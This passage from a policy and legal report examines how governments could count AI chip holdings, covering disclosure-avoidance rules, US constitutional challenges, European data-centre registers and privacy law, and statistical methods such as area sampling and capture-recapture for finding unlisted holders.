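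Businesses also lost their protection. Kincannon, who directed the Census Bureau from 2002 to 2008, notes that lists of the bureau's work from 1942 include disclosures of individual economic records as well as personal ones. The researchers concluded that the bureau had not broken the law, according to Fordham University. The wartime power expired in 1947.

A government would be most tempted to use compute census records in an emergency, such as when it feared losing an AI race or feared AI itself. So the risk remains even if, as a supporter of the census could argue, the 1943 disclosure happened only once, under a wartime statute, and Congress has since strengthened the penalties for leaks. Holders might also never learn that officials had used their records. The Census Bureau had no record of the 1943 request, and the researchers found the evidence in the files of the Commerce Department's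 chief clerk.

An agency can reduce this risk by collecting or keeping less data. EIA could ask for the number of chips in each state without asking for street addresses, or delete company names once it had checked the answers. It would then find it harder to follow up errors and compare the next year's figures, but a later Congress could not order it to hand over details it did not have.

### Publishing a total without exposing a company

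Even a total published without company names can reveal one company's holdings. Suppose a state has only three holders, with 600,000, 250,000 and 40,000 AI chips, and EIA publishes the total of 890,000. The second-largest company can subtract its own 250,000 chips and learn that the other two have 640,000 between them. That is the most the largest company can have, and it is less than 7 percent above the true figure of 600,000. If the second-largest company also knows that the smallest has between 30,000 and 50,000 chips, it can work out that the largest has between 590,000 and 610,000.

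Statistical agencies use a test called the p-percent rule to catch such cases. They suppress a total if the second-largest company could use it to estimate the largest company's figure to within p percent. That company's error is equal to the combined holdings of everyone outside the top two. The agency therefore suppresses the total when

*R* < (*p* / 100) × *x*₁

where *R* is what those smaller holders have and *x*₁ is what the largest company has.

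Here *R* is 40,000. If the agency sets *p* at 10, the limit is 10 percent of 600,000, or 60,000, so the agency suppresses the total. If *p* were 5, the limit would be 30,000 and the agency could publish the total. Agencies often keep their value of *p* secret, because someone who knew it could narrow the range of possible values for a suppressed figure.

The rule tests the second-largest company because it can subtract more from the total than any other company trying to estimate the largest one's figure. But the rule assumes that companies do not share their figures. If the second- and third-largest companies cooperated, they could subtract their combined 290,000 from the total and get the largest company's exact figure, 600,000.

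Suppressing one state's total may also not be enough. If EIA published a national total of 3,000,000 and a total of 2,110,000 for all the other states, anyone could subtract to get the missing 890,000. EIA would have to suppress another state's total or combine states. For example, if a neighbouring state had 20 small holders with a total of 100,000 chips, the combined total would be 990,000. The holders outside the top two would then have 140,000 chips, so EIA could publish the combined total at a *p* of 10.

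Another method is to add random noise, which means making small random changes to the published numbers. If EIA changed the total by up to 10 percent, it could publish anything from 801,000 to 979,000. After subtracting its own chips, the second company would get a figure between 551,000 and 729,000. An electricity planner would face the same uncertainty. EIA could instead ask the largest company to consent to publication, which might suit a company that had already announced most of its capacity.

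A national total of AI chips would probably pass the p-percent rule without any of these measures, because many companies outside the top two have substantial holdings. State and county totals, which are often the figures a utility wants most, would be much harder to publish where one or two companies own nearly all the chips.

### Facts and opinions

A company could also object that a compulsory form forces it to speak. The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, and it covers companies. Strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, requires the government to show that a law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass it.

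The manufacturers in the Oregon drug case also made this argument. The Ninth Circuit treated the reports as commercial speech and upheld Oregon's reporting duty under a less demanding test, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The judges would have preferred to apply strict scrutiny only to reports that required a political or ideological statement, but they did not adopt this simpler approach because Oregon won either way.

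Two other appeals courts have taken that approach. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit upheld a tax form for reporting cash transactions because it required people to report facts, not spread a message. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit upheld a duty on investment managers to report each quarter the names, quantities and values of the shares they controlled. A form listing a cloud provider's chips by model would be very similar.

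The government has fared much worse in court when it has required companies to state opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services might harm children. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it applied the same standard to a law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism.

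A government could therefore ask a cloud provider how many B200s it operated on 31 December, but asking whether a customer's model could help a hacker would be legally riskier. Lu makes the same distinction and adds that the burden on providers matters too, since they already collect many usage figures but would have to build new tools to inspect what their customers were training.

xAI's brief argues for a much broader right to silence. In its view, the First Amendment protects statements of fact as well as opinions, and the more lenient tests belong mainly to advertising. A chip count is not an advertisement, so on this argument a compute census might face strict scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit's answer was that a rule of that kind would endanger ordinary government forms, including the financial returns that charities file.

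A ruling against Oregon might not help chip holders. Judge Bea, who dissented on the speech claim, objected to making manufacturers explain their prices but accepted requirements to report some purely factual information, including each drug's price and total sales revenue. On 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its view of the case. It does this for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term, according to *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026).

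### Ordering a smuggler to declare

Suppose a trader in Los Angeles has 40 boxed H100s, bought with false papers for illegal shipment to China. Congress then passes a law requiring everyone with more than 16 H100s to declare them to BIS, with serial numbers and the seller's name. The trader could refuse by citing the Fifth Amendment, which says that nobody "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself".

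The privilege against self-incrimination does not protect corporations, as the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that even the owner of a one-person company must produce the company's records when they might incriminate the owner. Most large holders of compute are companies, so the privilege mainly limits registers that cover individuals.

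If the trader owns the chips personally, BIS would rely on *Shapiro v. United States* (1948). Shapiro, a fruit wholesaler, had to keep sales records under wartime price controls. Prosecutors used the records to convict him of breaking the controls, and the Court held that he had no privilege in records the law required him to keep. BIS could argue that a chip inventory is also an ordinary business record that the government needs for lawful regulation.

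The trader would cite two decisions from 1968. In *Marchetti v. United States*, a professional gambler had failed to register with the tax authorities, who made their list of registered gamblers available to prosecutors. Gambling was illegal in nearly every state, and the Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination was a complete defence to the charge. In *Haynes v. United States*, the Court reversed a conviction for possessing an unregistered sawn-off shotgun because the duty to register fell mainly on people who had already broken the firearms law.

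A general chip register is different because owning 40 H100s is legal and most people who had to declare them would have done nothing wrong. A court might compare it to a tax return. In *United States v. Sullivan* (1927), the Supreme Court held that a bootlegger had to file a return, though he might have been able to refuse to answer particular questions. The trader would probably have to declare the number of chips, but would have a better case for leaving the seller's name blank. If Congress limited the register to chips without valid export papers, the trader would have a much stronger argument under *Haynes*.

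The privilege would let the trader stay silent, but not lie. A false declaration would be a separate offence.

Congress solved the problem identified in *Haynes* by changing the gun register so that prosecutors could not use a registration against the registrant for an earlier or simultaneous crime. The Supreme Court accepted the new version in *United States v. Freed* (1971). With the same protection in a chip register, the trader would have to declare all 40 chips, but BIS could not use the declaration to prove that the papers were false. It would need other evidence, such as the seller's invoice, since the trader's privilege does not cover another business's records. If the trader did not register and inspectors later found the chips, prosecutors could charge the failure to register without proving where the chips were going.

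## Data-centre registers and their limits outside the United States

European governments already require data-centre operators to report every year on electricity, water and heat, but none asks how many AI chips a site holds.

### The European Union's database

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) implements part of the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive. The regulation applies to every data centre whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. That is half the threshold the EIA has proposed in the United States, and 50 servers with eight H100 chips each would reach it. Operators had to file their first reports by 15 September 2024. Since 2025, they have had to report on the previous calendar year by 15 May each year.

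An operator reports the site's name, owner, municipality, opening date and floor area. It also reports the site's total energy use, the amount used by the IT equipment, the water and renewable power used, and the heat reused. The operator must keep a record of the site's measurement points and meters for at least ten years.

Only one item that operators report resembles a measure of compute. They add up their servers' scores on SERT, a standard benchmark of server performance, using manufacturers' figures or another source, such as a table organised by CPU model. This method works poorly for AI servers, in which GPUs do most of the arithmetic. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU*, a study for the Commission by AIT, Borderstep and EY (2025), concluded that the measure could not capture the performance of GPU servers. Operators also need not count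 servers installed before the regulation took effect in 2024, so an operator could leave out a hall of H100s filled in 2023.

The regulation requires whoever runs a data centre to report on it. In a colocation building, that is the colocation firm, which may collect figures from its tenants anonymously. The Commission then gets one set of figures for the building and cannot tell which tenant has which servers. This prevents double counting, but a chip register built on the same rule would not identify the companies that hold the chips.

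### Who reported in 2024

AIT, Borderstep and EY estimated that the EU had 2,199 data centres. By June 2025 they had data for the first reporting round from 770 of them, or 35 percent.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
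| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Poland | 87 | 36 | 41% |
| Portugal | 87 | 4 | 5% |
| Twelve other countries with reports | 371 | 87 | 23% |
| Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | 173 | 0 | 0% |

Estonia did send figures for three sites, but as ranges, which the study could not use.

Nobody knows how many sites had to report, so the 35 percent is not a compliance rate. The estimate of 2,199 sites relies heavily on a commercial directory that data centres join voluntarily, and some of those sites are probably below the 500-kilowatt threshold. Of the 770 that reported, 608 were above it. The study also gives a total of 529 sites for Germany, from another directory, which would cut the German share from 73 to 63 percent. No national government could supply a complete count of the data centres on its territory.

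Some of the missing reports were late. Germany and the Netherlands missed the deadline for passing on their data, Ireland had trouble setting up a collection system, and operators ran into technical faults when uploading data for many sites at once. Colocation firms had a more lasting problem because their tenants control much of the information and contracts often forbid the firms to share it. The study team contacted national authorities and associations in countries with few or no reports and received one reply.

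Many of the reports that did arrive contained errors, and the study rated about 77 percent of the sites' data as reliable. The average site reported 17,075 kilowatts of IT power and about 19.8 million kilowatt-hours of energy a year, the equivalent of running at full power for only 1,160 of the year's 8,760 hours. The median figures, 1,287 kilowatts and 8 million kilowatt-hours, imply a more believable 6,200 hours. A few operators had probably entered their power in the wrong unit, which raised the average. A chip census would risk the same kind of mistake if it asked for operations per second, and the risk would be smaller if it asked for the number and model of chips.

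The next round of reporting had problems too. In the Dutch data for 2024, sites with 48 percent of the reported floor space gave no figures for total and IT energy, according to the Uptime Institute (2025), a research and certification company for data centres. A year later, Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) attributed part of the problem to operators' worries about confidentiality. Many large sites left out the main figures even though the EU had made reporting compulsory and promised secrecy.

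### Secrecy and the new labels

The public can see national and EU totals for the number of sites, power, energy and water, along with averages for efficiency. Governments see the reports from their own territory, and the Commission sees all of them. Both must keep all figures for individual sites confidential.

That blanket rule was not in the Commission's first draft, which said only that the Commission would publish the data in aggregated form. Tech Policy Press' *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll* reports that Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope both proposed the same confidentiality article in early 2024, and that the final text followed it almost word for word. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation* reports that Microsoft feared competitors and campaign groups would use freedom-of-information requests to get the data, and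 that the Commission turned down other changes the company and the association requested. The Commission has denied copying lobbyists' wording, according to The News' *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact*.

Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* reports that, according to ten legal experts, the EU rule keeping data centres' environmental data confidential probably breaches the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. One critic, the legal scholar Kristina Irion, argues that officials should decide case by case which information deserves protection (IViR's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to keep datacentre emissions secret*). A confidentiality rule for chip counts would be easier to defend, because the number of H100s in a building is much less informative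 about the environment than the building's water use.

The publication rules also protect only some figures. Averages for a type or size of site must cover at least three data centres, but the regulation sets no such minimum for a country's total energy use. Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta each had a single reporting site, so publishing a national total would have revealed that site's energy use. The study avoided this by withholding national results based on fewer than three sites. Even a total for three sites could fail the p-percent rule if one site were far larger than the others.

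The Commission published a further regulation on 21 September 2026 that will give each site a public label grading its energy and water use from A to G. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. As adopted, the regulation keeps a site's total electricity use secret, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). Sites that exclusively serve a country's defence and civil protection do not have to report. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had two months to object. Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess* reports that the regulation was still under scrutiny on 10 November, when a Spanish member of the Parliament's industry committee called for each site's consumption to be public.

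The labels could still help someone who wanted to count compute. In the March draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), each label names the site and its operator and gives its region and size band, such as 2 to 10 megawatts. If the final version does the same, anyone will be able to compile a list of Europe's larger data centres. The draft dropped the questions about data traffic, which operators had found hard to answer, but it kept the CPU-based measure of servers and added nothing about chips. The Commission could address chips in its review, which is due by the end of 2028 and may consider indicators for IT equipment and audits of the reported data, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026).

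### Germany, Norway and Britain

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023 set up a national register with a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts. The hypothetical drug-design company's 32 servers could together draw 326 kilowatts, so it would probably have to report if it ran them in its own building in Germany. In a colocation building, the building's operator would have to report instead. The lower threshold brought in a fair number of small sites. In the EU's first round, 57 of the German data centres were in the 100 to 500 kilowatt band, compared with 17 in France.

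The German register collects much the same data as the EU database and passes it on to that database. The register may shrink, because the coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to cut the act back to what EU law requires, which could mean a threshold of 500 kilowatts.

Since 1 January 2025, Norway has required data-centre operators to register with the Norwegian Communications Authority, though existing operators had until July of that year. Operators must state who owns and manages the business and what kind of digital services it provides. Ministers presented the register partly as a way to find out which sites were mining cryptocurrency, which they did not want using Norwegian power. A similar question could identify AI data centres, but it would not show how much compute they contain.

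Britain has treated data centres as a security problem. The government classed them as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 and brought the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to Parliament in November 2025. As introduced, the bill would regulate data centres with an IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner's business. The government expected the 1-megawatt threshold to bring in about 180 colocation sites. Operators would have to give the regulator basic details, protect their systems and report serious incidents. The worst failures could lead to fines of up to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

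The bill would also let the regulator demand information it needs for its work. A regulator investigating a break-in could ask which servers were affected. It would find it harder to justify a yearly inventory of GPUs, because a hospital's patient records need the same protection whether the data centre holding them also houses H100s or only ordinary servers.

### What China's authorities collect

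China publishes national totals for computing capacity, which no Western government does. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity, roughly its AI compute, at 788 exaflops in mid-2025. An exaflop is a million trillion operations per second. If the ministry measures at 16-bit precision, as is usual for AI, the total equals the capacity of about 800,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

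In China, a company that runs a commercial data centre needs a telecommunications licence and must report to the authorities in the first quarter of each year on its business and the networks it has built. The National Data Administration, a government agency created in 2023, also surveys data resources. Its survey for 2023 found more than 2,200 computing centres with a combined capacity of 230 exaflops, a figure that covers ordinary computing as well as AI. China's Statistics Law requires companies to answer official surveys truthfully.

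In May 2025 the industry ministry published a plan to connect computing centres so that customers can rent capacity across the country. It calls for a common system of identifiers for public computing resources. This would resemble a register of capacity offered to others, so a company that kept its chips for its own use might not appear in it.

None of these rules makes every holder list its AI chips by model. Officials seem to ask companies directly when they want that information. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had summoned companies including Tencent and ByteDance to explain their purchases of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Outsiders also have few ways to check the totals. Local governments have promised large computing centres, so they have a reason to report them as finished and busy, and companies with smuggled chips have a reason to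 hide them.

### Business premises under the human rights convention

The main limit on European registers is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, including Britain and Norway. It protects private life, home and correspondence. A government may interfere with these rights only if the law provides for it and it is necessary for a listed aim, such as national security, preventing crime or the country's economic well-being.

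Companies have some of this protection. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), French officials investigating bid-rigging in road building raided 56 companies on the same day, without a judge's authorisation, and took several thousand documents. The European Court of Human Rights held that a company's offices can count as its "home" and that France had violated Article 8, because the law gave the officials very wide powers with too few safeguards.

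*Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013) involved a situation closer to that of a data centre. Three companies shared a server, and tax authorities auditing one of them demanded a copy of everything on it. The companies objected that the copy would include other firms' files and employees' private emails. The court agreed that the demand was an interference but found it lawful by five votes to two. The authorities had given notice, the companies could complain, the copy stayed sealed while a complaint was pending, and the authorities had to delete it after the audit. No judge had approved the demand beforehand, but the court thought these safeguards were enough, partly because it allows governments more latitude with companies than with individuals.

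Asking for a yearly chip count is far less intrusive than copying a server. The companies in *Bernh Larsen* also weakened their objection somewhat by choosing to mix their files. Tenants in a colocation building keep their servers in separate cages, so they could more reasonably object to a demand that covered every tenant's records.

### The German census and the ownership registers

West Germany planned a population census for April 1983. Hundreds of thousands of people threatened to boycott it, and the Federal Constitutional Court suspended it two weeks before the start. In its judgment that December, the court recognised a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that people can in principle decide who learns what about them. It reasoned that no personal data was trivial any longer, because computers could combine harmless facts into a detailed picture of a person.

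The court nevertheless allowed most of the questions. It struck down provisions that would have let local officials use census answers to correct their registers of residents and let statisticians pass answers to other authorities. People could not tell how answers collected for both statistics and administration would be used. The government rewrote the law and held the census in 1987.

Applied to compute, the judgment leads to the same separation of statistics from enforcement that American statistical law requires. A German statistical office could ask how many chips a company had, but a law that also sent the answers to export inspectors would be open to serious legal challenge, at least where the holders were individuals. The court accepted in a 2007 case about access to bank-account data that companies can also rely on the right, but their protection is weaker and depends on how much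 the information matters to their business.

EU law requires each country to record the people who ultimately own its companies, and a 2018 directive opened those records to any member of the public. In *WM and Sovim v. Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access as a serious interference with privacy and data protection, because it let anyone look up an owner's name, nationality and stake out of curiosity, then keep and spread the information. The court did not object to the register itself, and authorities kept their access. It also recognised that journalists and campaigners working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information.

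A government could therefore keep a register of chips in Europe on much firmer legal ground than it could publish one. The ruling protects people, so it would give substantial protection to an individual with 20 H100s at home but very little to a company such as Microsoft.

### When the holder is an individual

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about living people, including sole traders. A chip count recorded with a hobbyist's name and address is therefore personal data, but a company's chip count is not.

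A hobbyist could not use the GDPR to refuse to report their GPUs, because an agency does not need consent if a law gives it a task in the public interest or obliges someone to report. That law must be proportionate, and the agency must tell people why it wants the data, ask for no more than it needs and delete the data when it no longer needs it. Under these limits, electricity planners would struggle to justify keeping the address of everyone with four gaming GPUs.

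Latvia's tax authority ordered a classified-ads website to hand over details of cars for sale, including sellers' phone numbers, every month with no end date. The Court of Justice held in February 2022 that the authority had to comply with the GDPR. The authority could request large amounts of data without suspecting any particular seller, but only as much as it needed for a specific purpose, and for no longer than necessary. Under the same conditions, an agency looking for second-hand H100s could probably get a marketplace's listings for server GPUs, but it would struggle to justify a permanent monthly feed of every graphics card on sale.

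### Powers to obtain data that companies already hold

Two recent EU laws let public bodies request existing data instead of asking companies to fill in a form. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, allows such requests in cases of "exceptional need". In a public emergency, such as a natural disaster or major cyberattack, a public body can demand data it could not otherwise get in time. If an AI system attacked power stations, officials could plausibly ask cloud providers for a list of their large clusters.

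Outside emergencies, the power is narrow. The body must need the data for a task assigned to it by law, such as official statistics, and must have tried every other way of getting it, including buying it. It can request only non-personal data, and small companies are exempt, which could include a cloud provider with 40 employees and a few hundred H100s. The act also bars the use of these requests to investigate offences, so they would not help in a search for smuggled chips. In November 2025 the Commission proposed restricting the power to public emergencies, which would end its use for ordinary statistics.

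The other law, a 2024 reform of European statistics, is better suited to a count. It lets national statistical offices and Eurostat, the EU's statistical agency, ask private companies for data if the data are needed for European statistics and unavailable elsewhere, or if using them would save many others from filling in forms. An office could ask a handful of chip distributors for their sales by model instead of sending a questionnaire to thousands of buyers. It could use the answers only for statistics.

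But the request must serve a European statistic, and none covers AI chips. EU energy statistics do include data centres' energy consumption, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), a March draft of the labelling rules, says the database should be a main source for those statistics so that operators do not report twice. The EU would probably have to legislate before Eurostat could add chips, much as EIA would have to show that a question about chips is a question about energy.

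### One demand in Frankfurt and Atlanta

Suppose the cloud provider with 20,000 H100s had its two buildings near Frankfurt instead of Atlanta, and a new law required it to send the government a yearly list of every chip's serial number and building.

An American court would mainly use the *Morton Salt* test of authority, definiteness and relevance. A European court would go further by applying a proportionality test. The government would have to show that the list helped to achieve a legitimate aim, that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that the benefit justified the burden on the provider.

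If the aim was to forecast electricity demand, the list would probably not survive a legal challenge in either place. In Atlanta, the provider would argue that serial numbers were irrelevant to a forecast. In Frankfurt, it could also argue that a total for each chip model would be enough.

The two approaches diverge more if the aim is to catch smuggling. Serial numbers are clearly relevant to that, so the provider in Atlanta could object to little except the volume of data. In Frankfurt, it could offer to keep the list itself instead and produce it when an inspector asks about a particular chip. The government would answer that an inspector has no reason to ask until somebody compares the provider's list with the manufacturer's sales, and that a company selling chips illegally could alter its own list. A European court would probably accept that answer for large companies if the law limited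 who could see the list and how long officials kept it. It might not accept it for individuals with one or two chips each, because finding a few stray GPUs would do little to stop large-scale smuggling.

The provider would have less protection from inspectors checking the list in Germany than near Atlanta, where they would need a warrant if it refused to let them in. The German constitution also protects business premises, but in a 1971 case about a dry cleaner the Federal Constitutional Court allowed officials to inspect them without a warrant under certain conditions. A statute must authorise the visit and state its purpose and scope, and the visit must be necessary for that purpose and take place during normal business hours.

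## How to count holders who are on no list

An agency can send a form only to holders it knows about. After the EU's first round of reporting, nobody could say how many data centres had failed to file, because no government had a complete list to compare with the replies.

A sampling frame is the list from which statisticians choose whom to contact. It causes coverage error if it omits some holders, lists others twice, or includes firms with no AI chips. The holders missing from a list of known data centres will mostly be small. The drug-design company with 256 chips in a colocation building would not appear, because it does not run its own building, and neither would someone who rents out 20 H100s from a garage.

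Farm statisticians face much the same problem. The US Department of Agriculture counts as a farm any place that sells, or normally would sell, at least $1,000 of farm products a year, which includes both huge ranches and families with a few goats. The department's statistical agency, the National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS), takes a compulsory census every five years. Its *Census of Agriculture Methodology* describes how NASS searches for farms missing from its list and corrects its totals for those it never finds.

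### Merging lists and removing duplicates

NASS starts with its own list and adds names from outside lists, such as those of seed growers, vets, licensed pesticide users and producers' associations. Past sources have also included lists of beekeepers and people who may tap maple trees for syrup. Most names on a new list are already on the old one. NASS treats the rest as potential farms and sends them a short form to check whether they farm. Before the 2022 census it screened more than 2.1 million records this way. The final mailing list had 2,879,343 entries, including 800,010 that were only potential farms, because NASS would rather write to some non-farmers than miss a farmer. In *Supporting Statement Part B*, the department's filing to OMB, Van Horn expects a list of about 3.9 million names for the 2027 census.

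For AI chips, the equivalent would be lists of server dealers' customers, colocation firms' tenants, electricity companies' large users, universities with federal computing grants, and people who offer GPUs on rental websites. Each list covers some holders that the others miss. The agency would need a legal right to obtain each one.

One company might appear on three lists, once under its own name, once under its parent's name and once under the address of its servers. NASS uses software that compares names and addresses. It drops a new name that clearly matches an old one, adds a name that matches nothing, and sends doubtful cases to staff. In a chip census, wrongly merging two holders would leave one of them out, and missing a duplicate would count the same chips twice. NASS also tells farmers who receive two forms to fill in one and return both. A chip census could do that too, and could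 compare serial numbers if the form asked for them.

### Thresholds and what lies below them

A cheaper approach, which statisticians call cut-off sampling, is to survey only holders above a certain size and estimate the rest. EIA's proposed survey would do the first part with its 1-megawatt threshold. Cut-off sampling works well if the holders below the threshold account for little of the total, or if the agency has other evidence about them.

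Without such evidence, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed number of small holders for each large one. Suppose a survey of every site with at least 1,000 chips finds 100 of them. If the number of sites grows tenfold whenever the threshold falls to a tenth, another 900 sites should have between 100 and 1,000 chips each, for a total of about 230,000 chips. If the number of sites only about triples, there should be 216 more sites with about 68,000 chips in total. Both assumptions fit the survey equally well, because it didn't cover sites with fewer than 1,000 chips.

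Scher and colleagues assume a curve of this kind, called a Pareto distribution, when they estimate how quickly officials could find AI clusters. They fitted it to data on AI supercomputers, so the curve is more reliable for large clusters than for small ones. An agency could check it by surveying a random sample of holders below the threshold every few years, if it had a list of those holders to draw from.

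### Area samples

An agency can count unlisted chip owners by sampling places instead of names, because every chip is kept somewhere. The National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS) does this for farms. It divides all US land outside Alaska into segments, and every June its interviewers visit a random sample and identify every farm there, whether or not it is on the mailing list. If they visit one segment in 200, each unlisted farm they find represents about 200 such farms.

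In 2022 the survey covered 14,015 segments, including 4,933 that NASS had added partly to find more of the specialist and minority farmers its list tended to miss. NASS posted census forms to 41,273 people from the survey who did not seem to be on the list, but only 1,913 of these records turned out to be unlisted farms.

The method would work less well for AI chips. An interviewer can see a field of maize from the road but would have to ask at every door about servers, and some people would lie. AI servers in homes are also rare. The United States has about 130 million households. If 20,000 of them had an AI server, a survey of 65,000 homes would find about ten. It could easily find five or eighteen by chance, so the estimate could be anywhere from 10,000 to 36,000. The agency could concentrate on industrial estates and university towns, where it would expect more chips per visit, but it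 would still need to sample ordinary streets.

### Combining a list with an area sample

A multiple-frame survey uses the list for the holders on it and the area sample only for everyone else. This suits a population with a few large holders who are easy to name and many small ones who are hard to identify.

Suppose the holders on an agency's list report 1,000,000 chips. The agency also visits one in 50 of the country's business premises and finds 12 companies that appear to be missing from the list, with 600 chips between them. Multiplying by 50 gives 30,000, for a total of 1,030,000. But if one of the 12 companies, with 100 chips, was on the list under another name, the total is 5,000 too high. Because the multiplication magnifies any mistake, NASS checks three times that a farm from its area survey is really missing from the list.

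### Reaching people through their contacts

Researchers who study drug users and other groups that avoid officials often ask members to recruit each other, so they don't need a list of names. In respondent-driven sampling, the researchers start with a few people they know and give each of them a few coupons to pass on. They pay for each interview, and the new recruits get coupons too.

People with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon, so the researchers ask everyone how many members of the group they know and give well-connected people less weight. An owner of AI servers who knows 20 other owners would count a tenth as much as one who knows two. The calculation assumes that people report these numbers accurately, pass coupons on more or less at random, and belong to one connected network. Hobbyists who meet in online forums might come close to meeting these assumptions, but smugglers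 probably wouldn't pass coupons on at all.

This method describes the group, but the researchers need an outside number to estimate its size. For example, if 30 percent of the recruited owners had bought from dealers whose records list 6,000 private buyers, there would be about 20,000 owners in all.

Another method, network scale-up, is to ask a sample of the public about people they know. Suppose 2,000 adults know an average of 300 people each, or 600,000 in total, and report that 60 of those have an AI server at home. That is one person in 10,000, which would mean about 26,000 owners among 260 million adults. People often do not know whether their acquaintances have such a server, which would make the estimate too low.

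### Capture-recapture

The overlap between two lists can show how many sites are on neither. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals by marking some, releasing them and checking how many in a later catch were marked.

Suppose list A, from a commercial directory, has 900 sites with AI chips. List B, from electricity companies, has 600, and 450 sites are on both. List A therefore includes 450 of B's 600 sites, or 75 percent. If B's sites are typical, A includes 75 percent of all sites, and the total is 900 ÷ 0.75 = 1,200. The general formula is

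*N* = (*n*_A × *n*_B) / *m*

where *N* is the estimated total, *n*_A and *n*_B are the lengths of the lists, and *m* is the number of sites on both. Here it gives 900 × 600 / 450 = 1,200. The two lists together name 900 + 600 − 450 = 1,050 different sites, so 150 are on neither.

The estimate depends on accurate matching. If staff failed to match 50 of the 450 shared sites because the names were spelled differently, the overlap would fall to 400 and the estimate would rise to 1,350.

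The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more or less likely to be on the other. If the directory had copied names from the electricity companies, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. If one list covered mainly colocation buildings and the other mainly companies' own sites, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. Van Horn notes that two samples are not enough to test this assumption. NASS would underestimate the number of farms if the June survey made farmers more willing to answer the census, and overestimate it if the survey annoyed them into ignoring the census. A third list lets statisticians check some of the links between the other two, but they must still make an assumption about sites on none of the lists.

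The simple version of the method also assumes the population does not change between the two counts. According to Van Horn, the estimate stays unbiased, though less precise, if farms open and close at random during the six months between the June survey and the census. But more AI sites are opening than closing. Suppose there were 1,000 sites in June, when list A included 900 of them, and 1,200 in December, when list B included half of them. The overlap would again be about 450 and the estimate 1,200, which is right for December but too high for June.

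Differences in site size are a more serious problem for AI chips, because large sites are more likely than small ones both to be in the directory and to stand out in electricity records. The next table splits the same two lists into large and small sites.

| Sites | On list A | On list B | On both | Estimated total | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 450 | 400 | 360 | 500 | 10 |
| Small | 450 | 200 | 90 | 1,000 | 440 |
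| Large and small, estimated separately | 900 | 600 | 450 | 1,500 | 450 |
| All sites, estimated together | 900 | 600 | 450 | 1,200 | 150 |

List A includes 90 percent of the large sites on list B but only 45 percent of the small ones. Large sites make up two-thirds of list B but only a third of the true total. The combined figure of 75 percent therefore mostly reflects how well A covers large sites, and using it for small ones leaves out 300 sites.

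The usual margin of error accounts for chance but not for a wrong assumption, so it would not show that the combined estimate of 1,200 sites is wrong. That margin is only about 40 sites either way. Splitting the estimate by size widens the margin to about 140, because the estimate for small sites relies on an overlap of only 90, but the range then includes the right answer.

Splitting sites into groups helps only if the sites within each group are about equally likely to be on a list. A small cloud provider that advertises online is easier to find than a laboratory of the same size that doesn't. NASS handles this with a statistical model that estimates each farm's chance of inclusion from its state, acreage, type and sales, and from its owner's characteristics. No model can correct for holders who have no chance of appearing on either list, such as someone who buys smuggled chips for cash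 and runs them on a private generator.

### How many farms the census misses

The National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS) uses capture-recapture to correct its census, with the mailing list as one sample and the June survey as the other. It estimated that there were 1,900,487 farms in 2022. Of that total, 55.5 percent came directly from completed forms, and the other 44.5 percent came from corrections for farms that were missing from the list, did not answer, or gave answers that led NASS to misclassify them.

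| Farm size | Missing from the list | Did not answer | Wrongly classified | Total correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 acres | 29.7% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 57.8% |
| 10 to 49 acres | 23.3% | 16.1% | 11.3% | 50.7% |
| 100 to 139 acres | 10.7% | 14.0% | 15.3% | 40.0% |
| 500 to 999 acres | 3.9% | 17.3% | 16.3% | 37.4% |
| 2,000 acres or more | 1.9% | 11.2% | 16.7% | 29.8% |
| All farms | 15.7% | 15.4% | 13.4% | 44.5% |

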